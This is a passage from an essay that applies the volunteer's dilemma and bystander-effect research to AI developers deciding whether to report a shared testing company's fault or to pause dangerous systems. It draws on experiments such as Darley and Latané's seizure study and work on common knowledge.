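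### When one developer has less to lose

Suppose A would lose 10 units by reporting, while B, C and D would each still lose 20. In the mixed equilibrium, A reports only 7 per cent of the time and the others each report 54 per cent of the time, although most people would expect A to report.

This happens because each player's probability of reporting has to keep the other players indifferent between reporting and staying silent. A loses little by reporting, so it is indifferent only if the others are very likely to report. They will report that often only if they can't rely on A to do it. If A loses less than about 9 units by reporting, there is no equilibrium in which all four players randomize.

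Diekmann noticed this oddity in 1993. Healy and Pate's *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* retells an example of his in which three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the non-swimmers go in. In their own experiment, Healy and Pate found that people volunteer less when it costs them more, as common sense suggests.

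A better prediction is the equilibrium in which the player who loses least by acting does so and everyone else leaves it to them. The mixed equilibrium is fragile. If B, C and D come to think A is slightly more likely to report, they will hold back, which gives A more reason to report, and this continues until only A reports. Theorists have shown that this outcome is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everybody behaves this way, a few people who behave differently do worse.

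*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) tested this with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of the other two or five players. Any victim could then pay to get everyone's money back. In some groups the price was 25 units for any victim, while in others it was 25 for one victim and 35 for the rest. A computer reshuffled groups and roles after every round.

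When costs were equal, each victim paid up 47 per cent of the time with two victims and 24 per cent with five. The chance that at least one of them did so was not significantly different. When costs were unequal, the victim with the lower cost acted 88 per cent of the time with two victims and 73 per cent with five, and the others mostly held back. In the last five of the 15 main rounds, the figure for groups of five victims was 84 per cent, no longer significantly below the 90 per cent for pairs. (Przepiorka and Diekmann looked for this improvement only after seeing the overall results, so they treat it as provisional.)

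Diekmann and Przepiorka's earlier experiment, reported in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015), had three potential volunteers. Somebody acted in 73 per cent of cases when costs were equal and in 81 per cent when one member's cost was slightly lower. Exactly one person acted in 50 per cent of cases with equal costs and 66 per cent with unequal costs, so the unequal groups also duplicated effort less often.

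Inequality therefore seems to help, because it gives a group that can't talk a way to pick somebody. Przepiorka and Diekmann leave open whether the lower cost matters as an incentive or only because it makes one person stand out. If standing out is enough, the developers might all expect the testing company's biggest customer to act. But the students knew from their instructions who had the lowest cost, and the larger groups still needed several rounds before their behavior settled. Four developers that find a new fault may get only one chance to act, and each may believe that another has better lawyers and is therefore better placed to do it.

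When players know how burdensome acting would be for themselves but not for others, a larger group has the advantage of being more likely to include someone who would find it easy. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that in this case members never become worse off on average as the group grows, even though the chance of success may rise or fall. This would do little to reassure the people whose computers are exposed, because they don't benefit from the effort developers save and care only about whether somebody reports.

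### Sharing the cost

Several developers could sign one report and share the cost. Weesie and Franzen analyzed the case where volunteers split the cost equally. A developer that signs would pay 20 units if it is alone, 10 if one other signs, and 5 if everyone does.

In the four-developer example, sharing raises each developer's chance of signing from 42 to 56 per cent and lowers the chance that nobody signs from 12 to about 4 per cent. In very large groups, the chance that nobody signs approaches 7 per cent instead of 20. Sharing doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that stays out while another signs still bears none of the burden.

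The students in Berne volunteered more when they could share the cost. When the cost was 40 points, the rate rose from 46 to 66 per cent in pairs and from 24 to 41 per cent in groups of four, but barely changed in groups of eight. When the cost was 80 points, the rate rose for every group size.

Sharing among all the developers would be much better than sharing only among those that sign. If the four agree beforehand to draw lots for who reports, exactly one always reports and each loses 5 units on average, compared with about 9 when only the signatories share. Weesie and Franzen note that rational players would all prefer the wider lottery if they could commit to it.

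A joint report may have another advantage, because volunteers can sometimes reduce the total burden as well as divide it. Anger from a regulator or the public, for example, may be easier to bear when several developers report together. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, find that when volunteers reduce the total burden in this way, the mixed equilibrium can sometimes be better for the group than having one member act alone, which reverses the usual result that every extra volunteer is wasted.

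### Not knowing how many others could act

A developer may not know how many others have found the fault. In theory this uncertainty should make it more willing to report. If there is more than a 20 per cent chance that developer A is the only one who knows, A should report even if any others who know would certainly report too.

A smaller doubt also makes reporting more likely. Suppose each developer that knows of the fault thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is alone and a 90 per cent chance that all four know. Each then reports with probability 52 per cent instead of 42. If all four do know, the chance that nobody reports falls from 12 to 5 per cent. But if only A knows, it stays silent 48 per cent of the time, because it is relying on companies that don't know of the fault.

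In 2018, Adrian Hillenbrand and Fabian Winter studied volunteering in groups of uncertain size. Ginzburg counts their work among the evidence that the basic predictions are fairly robust: adding players still makes each one less likely to act and the group less likely to succeed.

### What talking can do

If A, B, C and D can talk, the game becomes much easier. Suppose B says it will report and the others believe it. The others then prefer to stay silent, so B would lose 100 units by breaking its word and only 20 by keeping it. B therefore has reason to report even without a contract or a fine.

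But somebody has to say "we'll do it". The four agreed on their call that one of the developers ought to report, but talking achieved nothing because no company offered to and nobody named one.

Talking can even make things worse. One developer can try to leave the job to the other three by announcing that its lawyers won't let it report and then ending the call. This works if only one developer does it, but if all four make the same announcement at the same time and stick to it, nobody will report.

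A group can guard against this by agreeing in advance how to choose. In *The multiple-volunteers principle*, Goldlücke and Tröger propose a rule for assigning an unpleasant task without payment. Everyone says at the same time whether they volunteer. If the number of volunteers exceeds a threshold, one of them gets the task. Otherwise, it goes to someone who didn't volunteer. This removes the main reason to keep quiet. But a developer that didn't volunteer would have to accept the task if assigned it, so the four would need a binding agreement or an authority with power over them.

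In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed only if some fraction of their members take part, and in which each member's costs are private. They look for schemes that give members an incentive to be honest about their costs and follow instructions. In very large groups, a simple scheme based on volunteers does almost as well as any other. In smaller groups, the best scheme can do substantially better than no organisation.

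### Waiting for somebody else to go first

So far each developer has had a single chance to report, but in reality A can wait until Thursday and see whether B has reported. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) separates cases where players can see what the others do from cases where they can't. If they can't, they learn nothing by waiting, so he concludes that a rational player will act immediately or never. If they can, each must decide how long to hold out, hoping someone else will act, while the delay makes everyone worse off.

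Suppose each developer loses 5 units for every day the fault stays open, and everyone can see at once when someone reports it. A will be indifferent between reporting now and waiting a little longer if the 5 units it loses per day of waiting equal its expected saving from another developer reporting first. Another developer's report would save A 20 units, so the chance that one of the other three reports must be about 25 per cent a day. Each developer then reports at a rate of about 8 per cent a day, and the average delay before the first report is three days. With two developers it would be two days, and with very many it would approach four.

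In this version, someone always reports eventually, so the problem is delay. If outsiders together lose 30 units a day, they lose 90 units over a three-day delay. Developers that counted everyone's losses would still take about seven hours on average to report, though no delay is necessary.

Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff analysed a similar contest in 1984, in which each player privately knows its own cost of acting. In their equilibrium, players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first. The students achieved the same result with their instructions, but here everyone has to wait until that player acts.

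When costs are equal and everyone knows it, the contest has infinitely many other equilibria. In one, everybody expects D to give in, so D reports immediately. Developers therefore benefit from a reputation for stubbornness, and one known for public spirit can be left to do the reporting.

### Companies that meet again

The basic game fits strangers who meet once, but AI developers know one another. In the two Zurich experiments, groups broke up after every round to keep participants from forming relationships. A few companies that share suppliers will probably face several such faults, and they can remember who reported the last one.

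This lets the developers take turns. If A reports the first fault, B the second and so on, each developer loses 20 units on every fourth fault. Nobody has to punish cheats, because the developer whose turn it is does best to report as long as the others are relying on it.

Amir, Liu and colleagues, in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, ask when a group whose volunteers split the cost equally can sustain cooperation through repeated play, without an explicit agreement. This is always possible with one volunteer, hardest with two, and easier again as more join. A lone volunteer has no one to leave the job to, but if two share it, either can drop out and leave the other with the whole cost. Taking fairness into account as well, Amir and colleagues think it is best for everybody to volunteer.

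Repetition can also discourage reporting. If A reports the first fault, its rivals may expect it to report all the others. If A expects ten more faults, the first report could commit it to losing another 200 units, so it may prefer to lose 100 now to show its rivals that they can't rely on it. Players in the laboratory didn't face this problem, because the other players would not have recognised them in the next round.

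The game also assumes that the developers choose independently. If they all follow similar legal advice, the chance that nobody reports could be higher than 12 per cent.

A more serious worry is that *b* may be smaller than *c*. When a fault mainly hurts other people, a developer might lose only 10 units if it goes unreported and 20 by reporting it. A selfish developer would then stay silent whatever the others do, so reporting depends on the developers' concern for outsiders or on a law. Theorists call this the missing hero dilemma.

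Diekmann and Przepiorka also tested this game with costs that exceeded what a volunteer could recover from the thief, so selfish players would never have acted. Somebody acted in 44 per cent of cases when costs were equal, and in 60 per cent when one member's cost was slightly lower. So people will sometimes volunteer at a loss, and will sometimes agree silently on who should do it. But Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute the volunteering partly to a wish to punish the thief, and people are less likely to feel that wish towards a badly configured test environment.

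## What each developer knows about what the others know

The mixed equilibrium assumes that the fault is common knowledge. If it isn't, a developer's best choice depends on what it thinks its rivals know, including what they know about it. Two developers, A and B, are enough to show this. As before, a developer that reports loses 20 units, and each loses 100 if neither reports.

Suppose A knows about the fault and believes that B doesn't. B can't report a fault it has never heard of, so A should report it.

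Now suppose A discovers that B also knows about the fault, while B still thinks A doesn't. B will report it because B believes no one else knows, so A can stay silent and lose nothing.

B may then find out that A knows, without realising that A has found out that B knows too. B now thinks A believes it is the only one who knows and will report, so B stays silent. If A is aware of this, it has to report after all.

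The psychologist Steven Pinker goes one level further in an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from his 2025 book. A landlord sends you and another tenant a notice that someone must change the furnace's oil filter, or the building will lose its heating. You watch the other tenant take the notice out of his mailbox. He sees you watching, and you notice this, but your phone rings before he can get your attention. He thinks you don't realise he saw you, and that you will therefore leave the filter to him. So he will change it, and you don't need to.

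| The most that A knows | What A expects of B | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault | B does nothing | Report |
| B knows of the fault | B reports | Stay silent |
| B knows that A knows | B stays silent | Report |
| B knows that A knows that B knows | B reports | Stay silent |
| The fault is common knowledge | B reports 80 per cent of the time | Either |

With common knowledge, each developer has to assume that its rival is reasoning just as it is, so the mixed equilibrium returns and both stay silent 4 per cent of the time. In the other four rows, exactly one developer reports, as long as A is right about what B believes. In theory, uneven knowledge can therefore protect outsiders better than common knowledge does.

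### When both developers think they are a step ahead

A may be wrong about what B knows. Suppose A sees the testing company's letter about the fault on B's desk, and B separately hears that A received one too. Neither knows that the other has found out. Each thinks the other believes no one else knows about the fault and will therefore report it, so both stay silent.

The two developers would have done better knowing either less or more. If each had known only about the fault, both would have reported it, wasting 20 units on the second report. If each had also learned that the other knew it was aware of the fault, but not that the other had learned the same thing, each would have expected the other to hold back, so both would have reported.

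A therefore needs good evidence about what B believes before relying on B. A glimpse of a letter would hardly make A 80 per cent sure that B will report, let alone the 98 per cent sure it needs to be if it counts everyone's losses.

### An experiment with market traders

*Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that tested whether people reason this way. *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes the rules. More than 2,000 people, recruited online, imagined renting market stalls in groups of two or five. Each trader earned $1 a day. Occasionally the manager needed one trader to help get supplies, and whoever helped lost half that day's earnings. If nobody helped, the manager fined every trader $1. The participants knew that the market was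 fictional but the money was real.

This is a volunteer's dilemma in which *c* is half of *b*. In the mixed equilibrium, each trader helps 50 per cent of the time in a pair and 16 per cent of the time in a group of five. The manager would get no help from 25 per cent of pairs and 42 per cent of groups of five.

Sometimes a loudspeaker announced that the manager needed help, which gave the traders common knowledge. At other times a messenger told a trader privately. The messenger might add that the other traders also knew, whether they knew that this trader knew, and so on.

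Helping alternately rose and fell from one level to the next, as the theory predicts. People tended to help when they thought they alone knew, and to hold back when they knew about the others but thought the others didn't know about them. They helped more again at the third level and less at the fourth. After a loudspeaker announcement, the rate was in between. Pinker's account in Behavioral Scientist gives the direction of these changes but no percentages, so it doesn't show how close people came to 50 and 16 per cent.

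After an announcement, people also helped less in groups of five than in pairs. With private knowledge, or knowledge at one of the levels in between, group size made little or no difference. This fits the theory too, because if A thinks that B believes only it knows of the fault, A can leave the report to B, whether or not A thinks the same of C and D.

### Is responsibility simply diluted?

On the traditional explanation, people help less in a group because they share the responsibility and so each feels less of it. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the effect may come "not from a mere diffusion of responsibility but specifically from actors' strategic computations". (They mean the weakened feeling, whereas diffusion in the strict sense includes holding back for strategic reasons.)

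The argument is persuasive. At the second, third and fourth levels, a trader in a pair knows that two people could help. If each trader simply felt half of the responsibility, they would have helped about equally often at all three levels, but they didn't.

Fear of blame doesn't easily explain why people helped less at the fourth level than at the third, because the other trader knows that you know at both levels. Someone who favours the traditional explanation could still say that people feel more responsible when others could blame them, which would explain why people helped more at the third level than at the second. At the second level, nobody knows that you know, so nobody can blame you for doing nothing.

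The experiments leave a lot open, because a trader risked a dollar at most and nobody was in danger. Jarrett notes that Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the loss of realism. A company deciding whether to report has lawyers, managers and a public reputation, any of which might matter more than a guess about what a rival knows.

People also don't always reason strategically about each other. Across two-player studies with more than 1,000 participants, Krueger and colleagues found that people who volunteered were more likely to expect the other player to volunteer too. Strategic players should do the opposite and volunteer when they expect the other player not to. Krueger and colleagues think people project their own choices onto others. If executives do the same, a developer that plans to report may expect its rivals to report as well, and might then question whether it needs to.

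### How people recognise common knowledge

The market traders were told explicitly who knew what, whereas developers would have to work it out for themselves. Nobody can do this by going through an infinite list of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people can follow a few levels of these beliefs and otherwise rely on a simpler cue. If several people openly witness an event together, they treat it as public and assume that everyone knows that everyone knows about it.

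In the first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, the two are watering their garden when a car crashes in front of them. On average, participants were 88 per cent confident that Edward was thinking about the public event itself, and still 73 per cent confident that he was having a thought with six levels of belief about Sally's knowledge and his own.

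The participants also considered a thought with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They chose between commentators who disagreed about whether Edward had reason to believe it. When the event was public, 63 per cent thought he did. When only one character knew about the other's knowledge, 23 per cent still wrongly thought so.

In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons in which Edward and Sally are security guards at a library and a student spills coffee. When the guards saw the spill and each other, 89.5 per cent of participants accepted the 18-level thought. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 per cent accepted it.

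One of these cartoons closely resembles the developers' problem. Edward expects Sally to report the spill until he sees security footage of her watching him notice it. Because he now knows that she knows he saw it, he has moved from the second level to the third and can no longer count on her to report it.

De Freitas and colleagues made this kind of mistake themselves. While designing the second study, two of the three assumed that a story supported one more level of belief than it did, and the third spotted the error. A mistake of one level can lead a developer to do the opposite of what is best. A developer that receives a private letter might also wrongly conclude that everybody knows about the fault, and so leave it to the others. But the studies were small, and participants judged fictional characters rather than making decisions of their own, so the results don't show how often such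 mistakes would keep a company silent.

### Separate letters, one message or a name

How the testing company tells A, B, C and D about the fault can influence whether anyone reports it. The table shows what theory predicts if each developer counts only its own losses.

| How the testing company tells them | Each developer reports | Nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| Separate letters, and each developer thinks it alone knows | 100% | 0% |
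| Separate letters, and each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it alone knows and a 90 per cent chance that all four do | 52% | 5% |
| Separate letters that mention the others, and each thinks the others feel alone | 0% | 100% |
| One message to all four | 42% | 12% |
| One message to all four that names B | B 100%, the others 0% | 0% |

Separate letters work well if each developer believes it is the only one that knows. The only drawback is that three of the four reports are redundant. But a developer that uses an outside testing company will probably guess that other customers have the same problem, and may then rely on them to report it.

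The testing company could make matters worse by adding "we have also told your competitors" to each letter. A would learn that B, C and D know, but not whether they know that A knows. If each developer assumes that the others' letters lack that sentence, all four will stay silent. This is an extreme case, because most developers would probably guess that everyone got the same letter.

A single message openly addressed to all four developers comes close to creating common knowledge. It removes these misunderstandings, but it also removes any developer's reason to think the job is its alone. An email is a weaker public signal than a loudspeaker announcement because A can't see whether B has opened it. A developer can exploit this by not replying, so that it appears not to have seen the email. Thomas and colleagues, as quoted by Jarrett, point out that witnesses to an emergency can feign ignorance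 to get other bystanders to help.

They also suggest that people who ask for help by email can use the "cc" and "bcc" fields strategically. For example, the testing company could address its message to B and blind-copy A, C and D. B would think it alone knew and would report. The others would know that B thought so, and would stay silent. The authority would get exactly one report, but only because the testing company had misled B. If B later found out, it would have little reason to trust the company's next message.

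The testing company can get the same result honestly by writing to all four developers and asking B to report. A, C and D then expect B to report, so B's best choice is to report, just as if it had volunteered. This works even if B thinks the testing company has no authority over it, as long as B believes the others will leave the report to it.

All four developers need to see the request. If the testing company names B only in a private letter to B, the others may send reports that nobody needs. If it names B only in letters to the others, they will leave the job to B, which won't know it is responsible. The request could also ask C to report if it hasn't received a copy of B's report by Friday.

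Naming B doesn't solve the missing hero dilemma, in which B would lose more by reporting the fault than by leaving it alone. The market experiments varied what people knew, so they don't test the effect of naming someone. The Zurich experiments give some indirect support to the idea that naming someone helps, because groups acted more often when acting cost one member less.

### Why common knowledge helps more with a pause

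If both developers must pause to prevent the harm, A should carry on at every level of knowledge, and only common knowledge can change that. Suppose A knows that its own system and B's are dangerous, but thinks B doesn't know. A will expect B to carry on, and so expect to lose 120 units by pausing and 100 by carrying on. If B does know but thinks A doesn't, B will expect A to carry on, so B will carry on too, and A should do the same.

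De Freitas and colleagues give the classic example of two army divisions that will win if both attack, but suffer a disastrous defeat if either attacks alone. Each general must know that the other has heard the plan, that the other knows he knows this, and so on without end.

Real people are less strict than this, but they do respond to common knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) let participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a larger one, which they received only if their partner also chose to work together. The four experiments included 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

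Harvard's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes a game in which one player was a butcher who could make hot dogs and the other a baker who could make the buns. About 15 per cent of players tried to work together when they didn't know what their partner knew, about 50 per cent when they had one or two levels of knowledge about each other, and 85 per cent when both had heard the information over a loudspeaker.

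On the earlier figures, A should pause only if it is more than 20 per cent sure that B, C and D will all pause. If each of them decided independently and paused as often as these players cooperated, the chance that all three would pause would be 0.3 per cent with private knowledge, 12.5 per cent with the levels in between and 61 per cent with common knowledge. Only common knowledge would therefore give A enough reason to pause. With ten developers, the chance that the other nine would all pause would be 23 per cent with common knowledge, which is barely enough.

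Pinker co-wrote all these studies of common knowledge, so it helps that other researchers have found something similar. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) studied groups that benefit only if their members contribute enough in total. They conclude that common knowledge increases cooperation by reducing uncertainty.

Common knowledge helps with a pause because all the developers like the same outcome best. Once each knows that the others see the danger and how it could end, it has some reason to expect them to pause. But no amount of knowledge about what the others know gives A, B, C or D a reason to expect a report from B rather than from C.

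Common knowledge of the danger doesn't guarantee a pause, because each developer may still expect the others to carry on. Developers should therefore announce publicly that they will pause if the others do, though this wouldn't be enough in the prisoner's dilemma version.

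## When responsibility diffuses among bystanders and companies

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to report an emergency when they think others have heard it too. Students at New York University sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, supposedly about the strains of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he wouldn't be listening. One young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone cut out.

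The seizure and all the other voices were recordings. Of the students who thought nobody else had heard the seizure, 85 per cent went to get help before the microphone cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 per cent of the last group did. Students who hadn't reported it within three minutes never did.

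The groups were small (31 per cent is four students out of 13), so the percentages are imprecise. The students who stayed put didn't seem callous. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. Of 16 measures of personality and background, only the size of the student's home town predicted how quickly they reported, and you would expect about one such result by chance.

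### The story of the 38 witnesses

A newspaper story prompted the experiment. Kitty Genovese was murdered in Queens, New York, in March 1964, and two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour without phoning the police. Darley and Latané repeat the story, as do many textbooks.

*The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found that the court records don't support the story that 38 people watched the murder and did nothing. Nobody has produced a list of the 38. Three people testified that they had seen Genovese with her attacker, but none had seen him stab her. One saw two people standing close together and went back to bed. Another shouted and frightened the attacker off, and Genovese got up and walked around the corner, out of sight. The attacker later found her in a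 stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen them.

Some residents later claimed that neighbours had phoned the police after the first attack. New York had no emergency number at the time, and local officers were reportedly often rude to callers. If so, the residents had a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to how many others were watching. Companies might similarly hesitate to report a fault to an authority that treats them badly when they do.

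The evidence doesn't show that everyone behaved well. The assistant district attorney thought that more than 38 people might have heard the screams, and the prosecution kept two witnesses off the stand because their conduct had been so bad. The claims about phone calls also came decades later. Manning and colleagues don't dispute that people help less when others are present. But the murder is poor evidence for this, because most of the known witnesses saw little and may not have understood what they saw.

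### Four reasons for doing nothing

People in a group can fail to act for at least four reasons. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* (van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2016) describes three in its review of the research: relying on others, taking other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong (pluralistic ignorance), and fear of looking foolish. The fourth is the strategic wish to avoid the burden of acting, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The table shows how each might keep developer A silent.

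| Reason | What A's managers might think | What should make A more likely to report |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on others | "B has surely reported this by now" | News that nobody has |
| Pluralistic ignorance | "The others still use that testing company, so it can't be serious" | Independent evidence that it is serious |
| Fear of looking foolish | "If this is a false alarm, everyone will know we raised it" | A confidential way to report |
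| Avoiding the cost | "This is serious, but B can pay the 20 units" | A cheaper report, or proof that B won't send one |

Relying on others and avoiding the burden of acting are both diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, because company A is less likely to act if company B could act instead. Pluralistic ignorance is different because B's calm could mislead A even if B had no way to report the fault.

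The seizure experiment rules out pluralistic ignorance, because the students couldn't see or hear how anyone else was reacting. Fear of looking foolish is also an unlikely explanation for the effect of group size. The students did worry about overreacting, but a student who thought nobody else was listening could embarrass himself in front of the experimenter just as easily. The students may instead have relied on others to act or wanted to avoid the trouble, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. An experimenter could tell some students that nobody had reported the seizure yet. Those who had relied on the others should then go for help immediately, while those who wanted to avoid the trouble might wait a little longer.

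Asking people for their reasons doesn't work very well. Darley and Latané's students said the other listeners made no difference to them, which was clearly untrue of the students as a group. Some people interviewed for *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers* were more forthcoming. One had seen so many people around that going over didn't seem necessary. Another said the noise of a crowd would add to the panic, which doesn't fit any of the four reasons.

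Van Bommel's experiment is relevant to the fear of looking foolish because alcohol makes people less inhibited. The participants were 120 visitors to bars in Amsterdam. An experimenter knocked over a canister of 20 breathalyser mouthpieces and slowly began to pick them up. Some participants were alone with her, while others sat with two actors who glanced up and went back to their questionnaires. About 74 per cent of people helped when alone and 58 per cent helped when the actors were there, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

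When the actors were present, fairly sober people who helped started about a second and a half later, while helpers who had been drinking started about a second and a half sooner. This suggests some of the hesitation comes from inhibition. But drinking had no clear effect on whether people helped at all, and people who had been drinking may have paid less attention to the actors.

### How much other people's presence matters

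*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. Very roughly, this means that if half of people would help when alone, about 36 per cent would help when others are present. That drop is far smaller than the fall from 85 to 31 per cent in the seizure experiment.

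The bystander effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when the person causing the harm was present, and when helpers risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting, so they are more likely to help. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders weren't strangers.

An earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, suggests how much danger can change the effect of having another person present. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those who had another person with them did. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

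Bystanders to real violence may not follow this pattern. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes a study of camera footage in which the danger of an incident was unrelated to how likely bystanders were to step in. This may be because any street fight is alarming enough to remove most doubt about whether something is wrong.

### Whether you help and whether anybody helps

For the strangers whose computers are exposed, it doesn't matter whether A reports the fault as long as somebody does. The same was true for the man with the seizure, so Darley and Latané worked out how he would have fared with real groups of listeners who decided independently. Here are the results for the moment when his microphone cut out:

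| People who could report | Each has reported | At least one has reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

By then, the larger number of listeners almost exactly makes up for each one's reluctance, but earlier in the seizure it doesn't. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of the students who thought four others were listening had. So a group of five would probably have got the man help, but later than a lone listener would have.

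In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder reanalysed older studies and found that larger groups were *more* likely to help when communication between bystanders was limited. When bystanders could communicate fully, group size made no difference.

Most of these studies were experiments with a handful of people. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 91 per cent of the conflicts. Each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about a tenth, for example from 10:1 to 11:1.

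The cameras were in city centres with many bars, so some of the bystanders were probably drunk, which may or may not have made them more willing to step in. Philpot and colleagues also counted calming gestures as interventions, but couldn't count anything people said because the footage had no sound. Earlier studies based on police files and observers in bars had found that bystanders intervened in 11 to 74 per cent of cases. Philpot and colleagues think those methods missed a lot of what people did.

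Philpot and colleagues didn't compare people in crowds with people on their own, so their footage doesn't disprove diffusion of responsibility. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most people did nothing even though somebody nearly always helped. A group of four developers is less likely than a crowd of 16 to include one that acts. If each person had a 23 per cent chance of helping, independently of the others, at least one would help 98 per cent of the time in a group of 16, but only 65 per cent of the time in a group of four.

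### When to expect diffusion

Responsibility is most likely to diffuse when all of the following conditions hold, as they do in the four-developer example if no one has discovered a break-in yet.

| Condition | In the four-developer example |
|---|---|
| One act is enough | A single report gets the fault fixed |
| Acting is costly | A report costs 20 units |
| The others seem able and informed | All four know of the fault and can write to the authority |
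| Nobody can see whether the others have acted | A doesn't see B's letters |
| No role or rule singles anyone out | Nobody has named a developer to report |
| Blame would be spread | All four would have kept quiet |
| Delay does no visible harm | The fault has no known victims |

The first condition rests mainly on argument. If a job needs several people, A can't leave it to B alone. Fischer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since they found a weaker bystander effect when the other people present could give physical support. But such support can be welcome even when one helper would be enough.

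In theory, people have no reason to leave a job to others if they lose nothing by doing it, and Healy and Pate found that people volunteer less when it costs more. Even a small effort can be enough to deter them, such as picking up some bits of plastic in the Amsterdam bars. Fischer found a weaker effect when helpers risked physical harm, probably because such situations are usually obvious emergencies rather than because helpers had more to lose. Developers would mainly lose money and reputation by reporting, so they can't count on that exception.

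Bystanders seem to defer to more capable people for some tasks but not others. In the survey reported in *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, 33.5 per cent of people said they would use a defibrillator if no station or kiosk staff were around, compared with about 27 per cent if station staff were there. About 74 per cent would call for help in either case. Similarly, Darley and Latané's students were no slower to report the seizure when they thought the other listener had worked in an emergency ward, though there were only five students in that group, all of whom reported it. Anyone can fetch help, but using a defibrillator looks like a job for someone with training. In the experiments with market traders, people also held back when they thought that the others knew help was needed and that those others believed no one else knew.

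The fourth condition is less straightforward. Darley and Latané argue that when you can't see the other bystanders, you can tell yourself that one of them must already be doing something. But Stalder's results suggest that a group is no safer when its members can see and talk to each other, perhaps because seeing others do nothing makes the situation look harmless. A would benefit from knowing whether B has reported, but could be misled by seeing B carry on as normal.

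There is better evidence that singling someone out helps. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment in which people heard someone fall off a ladder. Students were less likely to help if another person was present, but trained nurses with someone else present were as likely to help as people who were alone. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's own experiment in Zurich, participants usually left the job to whoever could do it most cheaply. Neither experiment tested a formal rule about who must act, but a rule should be at least as clear a signal as a nurse's training.

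I know of no equally direct evidence for the condition about blame. Darley and Latané offer shared blame as an explanation, because when a group is at fault, each member is often punished only slightly or not at all. But they didn't vary how much blame the students could expect, so their results don't show whether blame mattered.

The evidence for the last condition is that the bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies, though the camera footage raises doubts about this. A seizure also forces people to decide quickly. But a fault that has sat in a test environment for a month looks much the same the next day, so there is no obvious moment when A has to stop waiting.

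### Do companies behave like bystanders?

The people in these studies acted as individuals, usually among strangers and for no more than a few minutes, so the studies don't show how often companies leave things to one another. There are arguments both for and against applying their findings to companies.

Companies have more time to think than the students in Darley and Latané's experiment did. A student who hears a man choking over her headphones may freeze, but A can hold a meeting and phone B. Still, the students who didn't help were undecided about whether to, and a company can remain undecided too. A report can wait weeks for legal review without anyone at A having chosen to stay silent.

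The lawyers could make a report more or less likely. They may know that the law requires one, or point out that A would be liable if someone were harmed. But they will also notice what A could lose by reporting, including the risk that people blame A for the problem. Van Bommel and colleagues note that bystanders sometimes have a similar fear that others will think they caused the accident. If A reports that systems under test can break into strangers' computers, a journalist's first question will probably be whether A's system has done so.

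Many companies also employ people whose job is to report incidents. Somewhat like the nurses, they can't easily tell themselves that reporting is someone else's job. But their role only determines who at A should report, not which of the four developers should. If the job description covers incidents involving A's own systems, it may not cover a testing company's fault that has not yet harmed anyone.

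Companies that deal with one another repeatedly aren't strangers, so the effect should be weaker among them if Fischer's finding carries over. *The Responsive Bystander* (2008) reports four experiments showing that larger groups can either encourage or discourage people from stepping in, depending on which social groups the people involved belong to. Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer discuss earlier work suggesting that, in a close-knit group, the pressure to follow social norms may grow with the size of the group. That pressure would help if AI developers had a norm of reporting hazards promptly, but closer relations could make silence more likely if the norm were to avoid embarrassing a shared supplier.

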